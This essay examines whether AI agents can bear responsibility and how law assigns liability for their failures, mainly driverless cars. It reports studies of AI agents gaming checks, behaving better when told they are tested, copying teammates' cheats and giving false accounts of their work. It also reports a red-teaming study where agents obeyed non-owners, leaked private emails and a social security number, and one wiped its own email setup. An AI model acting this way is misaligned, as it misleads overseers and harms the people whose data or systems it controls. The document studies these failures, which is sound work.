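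The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, so the models as a group did respond to the instructions. Eight still cheated under the strictest instructions, but this is weak evidence against responsiveness, since people also break rules they understand. The instructions made four models cheat more, which is harder to explain. The strictest version also combined a clearer rule with a threat, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the models responded to.

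Fischer and Ravizza require more for responsibility than sensitivity to input, which even a thermostat has. The person must be able to recognise some moral reasons, and the process that leads to her action must be her own. She makes it her own partly by coming to see herself as a fair target for praise and blame, which a child learns over years as adults thank her and tell her off. A language model can learn to write "I take full responsibility" from examples, but it is unclear whether this is at all the same as what the child learns.

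This reply weakens the York argument from voluntariness, but it doesn't show that any AI agent is responsible. A stronger argument that AI agents are unfit for blame would be that they lack understanding.

### Accountable without being responsible

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J.W. Sanders tried to avoid the question of whether machines have minds. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argued that something can be a moral agent if it can do moral good or harm and is interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

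Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable when it is the source of some good or harm. They reserve "responsible" for agents with the right intentions and other mental states. One of their examples is a search-and-rescue dog. The dog treats the search as a game and cannot be morally responsible for the outcome, but it still plays a leading part in saving a life. They also propose forms of censure suited to artificial agents, such as modifying, disconnecting or deleting a harmful program.

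Waymo's driving software fits this description fairly well. It was a source of danger on the freeway, and the company could withdraw and change it without anyone thinking it deserved to suffer. However, being accountable normally also involves having to explain oneself, as a minister does to parliament, and a rescue dog cannot do that. In Hart's terms, Floridi and Sanders describe causal responsibility and add a moral standard for judging the result.

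Their distinction is still useful to a company deciding whether to put an AI agent in charge of something dangerous. The company can measure how much harm the agent does, and remove it if the harm is too great, even though philosophers still disagree about whether the agent understands anything.

### How often agents cheat

One common failure is reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without properly doing the task. Researchers often call this cheating, a word that describes what the agent does without implying that it intended to deceive anyone.

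In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

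The choice of model matters to the owner of a chemical plant, because the worst model cheated almost eighty times as often as the best. Even the best may not be good enough. If it did 100 tasks a night, with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each, the chance of at least one cheat would be about 55%. Running a plant differs from Gray Swan's scenarios, so the real chance could be much lower or higher. The harm would also depend on the task, since a cheat on an inventory count would matter less than one on a pressure test.

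These rates can't be used to judge blame. A good lock that fails once in ten thousand uses is not to blame for a burglary, and a man who cheats at cards every week deserves more blame than one who cheated once.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a different benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Gray Swan had found their rates level. In one environment designed to tempt agents, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%.

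An agent that behaves better when told about a test will look more reliable in testing than it is on an ordinary night. Hernandez Delgado warned about this performative compliance. Whether the agent is fit for blame is a separate question. A human worker who stops cutting corners when the inspector walks in understands what the inspector is for, which makes the worker more blameworthy. The drop from 34% to 7% could reflect a similar understanding, or the extra sentence could have made the text resemble examples in which models behaved well.

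Agents can also pick up cheating from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

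A plant that ran several agents together would therefore need to test them together. Vaid's results also help show whether agents respond to reasons. When he changed only the label on the cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied it. Rejection is an obvious reason not to copy something, but it had surprisingly little effect. People also copy colleagues who cut corners, though, sometimes after seeing those colleagues caught, and we still blame the people who copy.

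### Whether agents give a true account

A night-shift supervisor who makes a mistake has to tell the day shift about it, but some AI agents do not report their mistakes. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

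Asking an AI model directly whether it broke the rules doesn't always reveal that it did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on exercises that required finding a hidden string of text in a simulated computer system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each exercise had clear rules and an intended route to the solution, and that all five models tried to get around them. Constantin's (2026) *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the testers asked.

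False accounts can also mislead people who are looking for cheating. When peralice read runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheats, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had described, and that the difference affected what the solution did.

An agent that gives false reports is poorly suited to a job in which others rely on what it tells them. A company can partly make up for this by keeping its own records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every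 one.

An agent that cannot be trusted to explain itself can still be answerable in Gardner's sense, because liars are answerable. A supervisor who hides a leak knows that she did something others would object to, and she could give her reasons if she chose. If an agent hides a breach because it knows others would object, it has more of the capacities on Hart's list than an agent that makes an honest mistake. Hiding the breach would then be evidence that the agent is fit for blame, even though it is also the behaviour that most disqualifies it from the job.

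However, a false report is not necessarily a lie. Training may have rewarded a model for reports that sound confident and complete, so that it writes "task finished" whether or not the task is finished. Such a model is not hiding anything, because what happened has little effect on what it reports. To distinguish this from lying, researchers would have to find out whether the model registered the breach and whether that affected what it wrote, which they cannot learn just by counting false reports.

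### Whom the agent answers to

A ship's mate has to know that he takes orders from the captain and not from a passenger. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), AI agents often failed to make this kind of distinction. Six language-model agents each had their own email account, file storage and virtual computer, and an owner who controlled their setup. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Most of these researchers did not own the agent they were dealing with.

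One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash let slip to others that there was a secret, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and it eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. After checking with her again, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the email software by hand.

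Ash did ask for confirmation before doing something drastic, as a careful assistant would, but it asked the wrong person. In another case, a researcher who did not own Ash claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which were unrelated to him. He then asked for the emails' contents and got the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number in one of its owner's emails, but disclosed the number when the stranger asked for the whole email.

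The agents did refuse to help fake the sender of an email. One also refused a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private address in the process. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in an early version of the software, so their cases show that these failures happen but not how often. They judge that the agents could carry out limited tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to the owner.

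This is a serious defect in a safety role. A plant agent that treated a contractor's email like an order from the plant manager could open a valve for anyone who sounded urgent enough. A company could reduce the danger by restricting who can send the agent instructions, but the agent would then depend on that restriction rather than on an understanding of whom it works for.

The day after Ash wiped its email, its owner asked it to write a public post about what had happened. Ash wrote that nuclear options work, and that it could refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". Gardner asks only for an intelligible reason, and Ash gave one, though it was a bad one and wiping the email had not even worked. But stories about people who stand up to authority are common in language models' training text, so a model might write such a post even if the idea had played no part in what it did.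 Shapira and colleagues do not claim that it had played a part. They use words such as "believed" only as shorthand for behaviour, and keep "responsibility" for people and institutions.

### Building agents that give and demand accounts

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, the computer scientists Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose designing agents to take part in accountability by explaining what they did, asking others to explain, and using the answers to do better. Most work on accountable AI instead concerns how people can hold a system to account.

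Research on public administration divides accountability into three phases. First, one party gives an account of its conduct. The other party then questions it, and they debate the answers. Finally, the questioner reaches a judgement and may demand a remedy. An AI agent would have to prepare for this before it acted. It might choose a plan it could defend later and decide which information to keep in case someone asked.

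In their example, set after an imaginary earthquake, a robot taking supplies to the disaster zone has to make way for another that is rescuing casualties. On its new route it meets an obstacle that is not on the map, and the supplies arrive hours late. The human operator asks why it did not request a special mapping flight. The robot replies that its rules allow this only if its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots.

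The robot's account is useful because it is true and specific enough for the operator to find the rule that caused the delay and change it, which is what Leveson hopes to get from an accident investigation. The robot can give this account because it followed an explicit rule that it can look up. A language-model agent has no such rules to consult for most of what it does, so it may give reasons that never guided its actions. The simpler robot's explanations are therefore more reliable, although the robot is a less plausible candidate for blame.

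Cranefield and Oren also expect accountability to motivate agents, arguing that a rational agent will put more effort into goals that someone can penalise it for missing. This would work only if designers gave the agent something to lose, such as a score that it tried to keep high. Even then, a lower score would not compensate anybody, and someone else would usually have to repair the damage, as Ash's owner did by reinstalling the email software.

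An agent built this way could ask a technician why a valve was still leaking and reject a poor answer. But nothing in the design would give it a grievance if the technician had let it down.

In the earthquake story, only people demand accounts, but people also have to give them. The operator postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often, and several of them stop working. Her supervisor finds that the operator never asked a technician whether this was safe, and makes consulting one compulsory. The remedy is a new rule, as it was for the robots, but the supervisor could also be angry with the operator, and the operator could apologise sincerely.

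## Who is legally liable when an AI agent fails in its role

Suppose a driverless taxi enters a marked construction closure at night and breaks a road worker's leg. One company developed the driving software and another operates the taxis. The developer had tested the software on hundreds of closures, but none with this arrangement of cones. The day before the accident, the operator learned that another of its taxis had driven into a similar closure, but kept the fleet running. The worker wants somebody to pay her medical bills and lost wages.

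A claimant cannot sue the software, so she needs a firm to sue and a legal ground for suing it. Common-law countries such as the United States offer four main grounds, and only vicarious liability requires that the software itself had a duty.

| Ground | Whom she would sue | What she must prove | Must the software have had a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Developer or operator | The firm owed her a duty of care and broke it, and the breach caused her injury | No |
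| Product liability | Developer or car manufacturer | The product was defective and the defect caused her injury | No |
| Strict liability | Whoever the rule names | The rule covers this activity, which caused her injury | No |
| Vicarious liability | Operator, as employer | Someone working for the firm committed a tort (a civil wrong) against her in the course of that work | Yes |

### Negligence

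Injured people who sue human drivers usually claim negligence, according to the National Academies. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which is about making the rules of the road readable by computers, lists four elements of such a claim: an injury, a duty of care that the defendant owed the victim, a breach of that duty, and a reasonably direct link between the breach and the injury.

The worker would argue that the developer should have tested more arrangements of cones. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) lists several ways a software vendor might breach its duty, including errors it could have detected, gaps in the system's knowledge, inadequate warnings and a failure to keep that knowledge up to date. The untested arrangements look like a knowledge gap. But the developer is negligent only if a reasonable developer would have closed that gap, and a jury might think that hundreds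 of test closures were enough. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society distinguishes negligence, which concerns the manufacturer's conduct, from strict liability, which concerns how the product behaved. Even a careful company could therefore be strictly liable if it made a dangerous car.

Her case against the operator is stronger, because the operator knew about the earlier incident. It might reply that nobody could have predicted what the software would do at this closure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is no defence. A defendant need only have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, so an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

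In each case, the duty belongs to the firm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Blycha and colleagues report that California took the same approach in a much larger case on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state's complaint is about the company's conduct, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

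### Product liability

The worker could try to show that the developer's product was defective instead of showing that the developer was careless. American courts commonly judge a design by whether it is less safe than consumers expect, or by whether its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, her expert would probably have to describe a safer design that the developer could have used at a reasonable cost, such as one that stops the car whenever the cones ahead do not match its map. The expert would need access to the software and perhaps months to study it, which could cost more than the worker would recover in damages for her broken leg.

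There is also some doubt about whether software is a product. Mukherjee and Chang note that an influential restatement of American law defines products mainly as tangible property. A taxi is tangible, so the worker can at least claim that it was defective. A technician injured by an AI agent that supervises a chemical plant from a distant data centre would find it harder to identify a defective product.

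The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products settles that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Courts can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Blycha and colleagues point out that Article 7(2) requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI.

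Neither the American nor the European rules require the product to have done wrong. A car whose software drives it into road closures is defective in the same sense as a car whose brakes fail, and neither case depends on whether the software or the brakes had a duty.

### Strict liability

The law sometimes makes a person pay for harm that involved no carelessness or defect. If a tiger escapes from a well-built private zoo and mauls a neighbour, its keeper is liable even though the tiger had no duty to stay inside. Mukherjee and Chang use the law on animals to illustrate that a victim sues the owner or keeper, never the animal.

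American courts extend strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, but not to ordinary driving, so the road worker would need a statute to rely on it. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2444* (2024), which went to committee that January, would impose strict liability for test vehicles. A victim would have to prove only that the vehicle physically caused the loss and how large the loss was. The manufacturer could not defend itself by blaming a human safety driver, such as the one prosecutors charged after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its only defence would be that the claimant had acted deliberately and out of malice. A worker who tripped and fell in front of a slow-moving test car could therefore recover, even if no driver could have stopped in time.

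It is unsettled whether firms that deploy AI agents should be strictly liable for them. Blycha and colleagues fear that companies would stop using agents if they had no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They propose a registry and other infrastructure for this purpose, so their argument supports their own design. Blasting companies already buy insurance against strict liability, but they can estimate how often blasting goes wrong. Insurers have much less evidence for estimating how often a newly deployed agent will fail.

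### Why vicarious liability needs a tort

The worker would have had a simpler case if a human had been driving the taxi. An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee well. She would have had to prove that the driver worked for the company, was doing the job at the time, and drove carelessly.

Vicarious liability would also be useful against a driverless fleet. A taxi could drive badly even by a learner's standards although the developer had tested everything a reasonable developer would test and the operator had received no warning. Neither firm would have been negligent, but vicarious liability seems to suit this case because it depends on bad driving, not bad management.

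However, an employer is not vicariously liable for every injury an employee causes. Suppose the human driver has a heart attack without warning and the taxi rolls into the closure. The driver has injured the worker while working for the company, but has broken no duty of care and so has committed no tort, so the company is not vicariously liable to the worker. If software is driving, the worker must show that its mistake was more like careless driving than like the heart attack. She can do that only if the software had a duty to drive carefully, which is one of O'Keefe's reasons for giving AI agents actual duties.

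An employer can be liable even when the employee is not. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a woman sued her husband's employer after he negligently injured her while working. New York did not then allow a wife to sue her husband for such an injury, and the company argued that it could not be liable if he was not. The state's highest court disagreed because the husband's immunity protected him from paying, but he had still done wrong. The employer was therefore liable, much as the government is for a careless postal driver.

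A further obstacle is that the relationship between a company and its software does not fit the standard American definition of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes this definition, in which one "person" agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Software is not a legal person and cannot agree in this sense. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court allowed a claim that the supplier of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent, but the alleged agent was the supplier, not the tool.

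A court could avoid these problems by taking the fictive approach that O'Keefe describes. It would judge the taxi's driving as if a human were driving and make the operator pay. Either this approach or giving the software a real duty would change the doctrine, and most judges would probably prefer to leave that to a legislature.

### Statutes that make the software the driver

Several American legislatures have partly done this. Their laws make the driving software the legal driver of the car but assign traffic tickets to someone else.

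Texas did so most explicitly. In 2017 the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* proposed treating the owner of a driving system as the car's operator, solely for applying traffic law, and this became the state's rule. In 2025 the Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* replaced the owner with the software. While the driving system is engaged, it now "is the operator of the vehicle" for purposes that include traffic law. Any citation goes to the car's owner or, if the state has authorised a company to run the car commercially, to that company. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that companies have needed this authorisation for commercial driverless services since 28 May 2026. The department can suspend the authorisation if a car is unsafe and endangers the public.

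Read literally, the Texas act gives software a duty without liability. The rule that operators must stop at red lights now applies to the driving system, but only a person or firm can receive the ticket. The act also addresses one duty to the car itself, requiring that after a collision the car, a person acting for it or any human driver follow the state's accident rules, which include stopping and helping the injured. This wording is hard to square with the York group's argument that AI systems have no legal duties because no legal system treats one as a person. Texas has not made the software a person, but it has made it the operator, and traffic duties apply to operators.

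On a more modest reading, calling the software the operator establishes whose driving a police officer should judge when an empty car runs a red light, without implying that the software owes anybody anything. The police need to know this because traffic rules are mostly instructions to drivers. Some details favour this reading. Texas exempts automated lorries from any rule that could reasonably apply only to a human driver. The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee* reports that in Tennessee the software, unlike a human driver, is not responsible for making sure that children wear seat belts. Legislators seem to have given the software the parts of the driver's job that it can do. Both readings lead to the same ticket for the same company, so Texas courts may never have to choose between them.

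Arizona similarly separates the role of driver from liability for traffic violations. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, the engaged system is considered the driver when police assess compliance with traffic law. Before a car can run without a human driver, someone must file a statement acknowledging that they may receive the citation. That person is liable because they agreed to be, even though they weren't driving.

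None of these tickets would pay the road worker's medical bills. Texas requires automated cars to have liability insurance or an equivalent, but insurance pays only when somebody is liable. In Tennessee, making the software the driver can leave the victim with one fewer defendant. Section 55-30-106 of the Tennessee Code treats the software as the driver when a court decides whether the car's owner is liable, provided that the owner used it reasonably and followed the manufacturer's instructions. The owner can then argue that they were not driving, and the victim must turn to product liability or another part of the ordinary law, which the section does not change.

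Michigan's general rule, in the Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles*, resembles Arizona's, but the state goes further for fleets that a manufacturer owns or controls and runs within boundaries it has chosen. For these fleets, the Legislature's *257.665b Participation of motor vehicle manufacturer in SAVE project* makes the manufacturer assume liability for every incident in which the driving system "is at fault", subject to the state's insurance law. This is close to vicarious liability, with the software in the employee's place. The section does not define fault for software, so a court would have to find a standard elsewhere.

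### Making the company the driver

A legislature can keep the role and liability together by giving the role to a company. The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a model law that states may adopt, gives it to an "automated-driving provider". Under the Act's definition of a driver, quoted in the Alabama Transportation Policy Research Center's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2022), a provider that has designated a vehicle as its own is the vehicle's "exclusive driver" during automated operation. The Arizona Legislature's 2026 bill *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* would make a registered manufacturer or operator the driver in place of the software. The Texas Legislature's 2025 bill *An Act relating to the operator of an automated motor vehicle* proposed to make the manufacturer the operator when a court decides who is liable for a collision.

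California has moved towards holding the manufacturer responsible, though it began with a different rule. In 2018 the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, listed it among five states that treated whoever caused the automated system to engage as the driver. That rule made more sense when a person sat in the car and pressed a button than it does for a taxi that a computer dispatches. AB 1777, a 2024 statute, created notices of noncompliance, which police have been able to give manufacturers since July 2026 and which do not require them to decide whether the software broke a duty.

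Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must identify an "authorised self-driving entity" before it authorises a car as self-driving. This entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the legal test for driving itself safely and lawfully, and regulators can fine it. The "user-in-charge", a person in the car who could take over, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer must pay the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act is law, but the government planned to bring the full scheme into operation only in the second half of 2027.

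The British approach is less likely than the Texas one to create a duty that nobody answers for, because regulators can punish the same entity that must keep the car safe. The Texas approach lets existing traffic rules carry over almost unchanged, but it works only if a second rule specifies who pays. The Tennessee section shows what can happen when that second rule is incomplete.

### The computer driver

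In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman suggest that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". A victim could claim that the computer driver had been negligent, and the manufacturer would be liable for the damage. The software would be at fault if it drove worse than a reasonable human driver. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) distinguishes a reasonable driver from an average one, who sometimes texts at the wheel.

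The main example in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) is an automated car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat that the manufacturer provided for napping. The police arrest the owner. A human driver who ran the light would normally be negligent simply for breaking the traffic law. Koopman and Widen want the same rule to apply to the car's computer, so that the pedestrian's family would need to prove only what the car did at the junction. They would keep product liability available but consider it too slow and expensive for everyday crashes.

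Koopman and Widen also use the proposal to answer a common industry argument that driverless cars deserve leniency because they reduce deaths overall. They think a computer driver's good average should not excuse negligence in a particular case, just as courts do not excuse a person's negligence because of a good record. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients is still liable for running over a cyclist, and a driver with forty clean years is still liable for running a red light.

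*House Bill 2444*, a Washington State Legislature bill with the same structure as their proposal, shows what such a statute could look like. It says that a computer driver "owes a duty of care" to the people its driving might affect, and must take the care the law requires of an attentive and unimpaired human. Breaking traffic law normally breaches this duty, as does handing control to a human who could not reasonably be expected to take over. The manufacturer must be a defendant in every lawsuit alleging a breach, and courts enforce the judgment against it. To stop firms from blaming each other, the bill gives every computer driver exactly one manufacturer, defined as the last firm in the supply chain with a real technical ability to prevent the negligence.

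Under this bill, the road worker's trial would be short. An attentive human would have seen the cones and stayed out, so the computer driver breached its duty, and the developer would pay. Nobody would have to examine the software or count the test closures. If the developer thought the operator should share the cost for ignoring a warning, the two firms could argue about that separately.

The human standard is less helpful when software has abilities that people lack. Suppose the taxi's radar detects a worker in fog so thick that no human driver could have seen her, and the car hits her anyway. The computer driver has arguably driven as well as an attentive human would have, although it could easily have stopped. The bill does not limit other remedies, so she could still claim that the car was defective, but she would again need to hire experts. Juries would also struggle to apply the standard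 to jobs with no familiar human equivalent. Almost every juror has driven a car, but few know what a reasonable chemical plant supervisor would do, let alone one that reads four thousand sensors at once.

Widen and Koopman call the computer driver a legal fiction, and the bill's main rule would work just as well without it. A legislature could make a manufacturer liable for any harm its car causes by driving in a way that would be negligent in a human. This rule would lead to the same payments without assigning the computer a duty. Vicarious liability may therefore need only a standard for the AI agent's conduct and a rule about who pays when the agent falls below it, rather than an agent with a duty.

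The practical reason to keep calling driving software a "driver" is that it leaves the software under state authority. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while the states regulate drivers and decide who is liable for crashes. Widen and Koopman worry that if the law treats driving software only as equipment, the states will lose control of liability to the federal government. This is a good argument for the label, but it doesn't bear on whether software can owe anyone a duty of care.

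### Giving the agent money of its own

A more radical proposal is to make the AI agent a legal person, give it assets or insurance, and let the road worker sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The Commission did not take it up. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) applies a similar idea to an economy in which AI agents are legally identifiable businesses that deposit a stake and lose some of it if they break the rules. Ruan works for a foundation whose own cryptocurrency token would supply the stakes.

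The proposal has advantages for victims. They would not need to work out which of several firms was to blame, and compensation would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. Vicarious liability would also be easier to apply, because the agent would be a legal person with its own duties, and a company could employ it.

But the arrangement could protect companies better than it protects victims. A firm could register each taxi's agent as a separate legal person and give it $50,000. If a crash cost the worker $400,000, she could win her case, empty the account and still be $350,000 short, while the firm kept its profits. Corporations allow something similar, though courts sometimes make the owners of an underfunded company pay its debts. A legislature could also require each agent to have enough money or insurance, but the insurance would pay the worker whether or not the agent was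 a legal person. Texas already requires insurance for automated cars, and British insurers pay first without anyone suing the software.

Taking money from the agent might also fail to prevent the next accident. If the developer has to refill the account, the fine falls on the developer, which then has a reason to fix the software. Otherwise, the loss matters only to the extent that the agent changes its behaviour in response. Ruan's stakes have the same weakness, and they would compensate a victim only if the rules sent her the forfeited money.

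Deciding how many legal persons there would be is also hard. One version of the driving software might run in 3,000 taxis. If each taxi's copy is a separate legal person, a judgment against one leaves the same fault in the other 2,999. If all the copies are one legal person, a single terrible crash could use up the fund meant to compensate every later victim.

Shipping law allows lawsuits against objects. After a collision, a claimant can often sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim without supposing that the ship had a duty to steer carefully. The ship is a convenient defendant because it is valuable and in the harbour. A court could seize a self-driving taxi in the same way. Seizing a copy of the driving software would achieve less, since the developer would have other copies and a buyer could do little with the seized copy without the developer's help.

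Legal personality would not help victims collect damages even where it looks most useful, which is when there is no firm to sue. For example, if an agent copied itself onto rented computers and nobody admitted to having started it, nobody would have registered it or given it a fund to pay judgments from.

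## Responsibility gaps and the human operator who takes the blame

If nobody admits to having started an AI agent, its victim has no one to sue. A similar gap could arise even when everyone knows which company runs the agent. If only people and firms can answer for an agent's failures, perhaps none of them can fairly be held answerable, because none could have predicted or prevented what it did. Or the blame may fall on whoever was nearest to the machine, such as a safety driver with little influence over how it works. These two concerns are the main objection to separating role responsibility from liability.

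### Matthias's argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines do some things for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

(1) A person can justly be held responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it behaves and has enough control over it.

(2) A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so its maker and its operator lack that knowledge and control.

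(3) The machine is not responsible either.

(4) So nobody is justly responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias thinks society could avoid this only by giving up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic.

Matthias supports (1) by looking at how we treat ordinary products. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over the machine and therefore responsibility for it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. No manual can list what a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply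 that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors even if its makers did everything right.

This problem can arise even when a machine does not learn after deployment. A developer who freezes a language model's weights before release may still be unable to predict in detail what the model will do.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. As a claim about the law, (1) is false, because strict liability makes firms pay for harm they could not have prevented. It is much more plausible as a claim about blame.

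The usual reply is that a firm can be to blame for releasing something it knows it cannot predict. A man who sets off fireworks in a dry field knows that a spark might start a fire, even if he doesn't know which one. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". For most victims it would be the main point, because they care more about who decided to take the risk than about who foresaw the particular error.

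The reply works less well for a careful company. The man with the fireworks is reckless because the danger far outweighs the fun. A company is not reckless if it tests its driving software thoroughly and has good evidence that the software will prevent more deaths than it causes. If the software then kills someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, the company can pay the victim's family, but there may be nobody to blame.

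People accept that no one is to blame when a healthy tree falls on a walker in a storm. They find this harder to accept when a driverless taxi runs a red light, because a human driver who did the same would be in the wrong, so they look for a wrongdoer. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters if there is none. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts them into those who doubt that such responsibility gaps exist, those who accept the gaps without much concern, and those who are concerned but disagree about whether anyone can fill them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. The philosopher Munch sees an advantage in gaps because they spare people unfair blame. *What's my role?* rejects this, arguing that leaving responsibilities unclear exposes people to unfair blame.

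### Four kinds of gap

Matthias describes a gap in which there is no one to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI can also create gaps in other kinds of responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
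| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | A doctor who cannot tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

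All of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies have long caused harm to which hundreds of people each contributed a little. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes it worse by adding more contributors and making the result harder to foresee. In their example, an automated car depends on a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Each of these people and organizations might have a good excuse after a crash.

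Legal reform can only partly address responsibility gaps. Strict liability would compensate the victim of a crash that was nobody's fault, but it would not help a doctor explain an AI-assisted diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough.

Active responsibility is the closest of the four to Hart's role responsibility, because it concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. A gap in active responsibility is also the one engineers are most likely to create by giving software a safety role. If a safety file makes the software responsible for detecting pedestrians, each engineer may assume somebody else has checked whether it can. After an accident, they could all truthfully say that checking was not their job, so the gap in active responsibility would have become a gap in culpability. A company can prevent this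 by naming the people who must make sure the software does its job.

### Crumple zones and sinks

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly blame an automated system's failure on a human who had only limited control over the system. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

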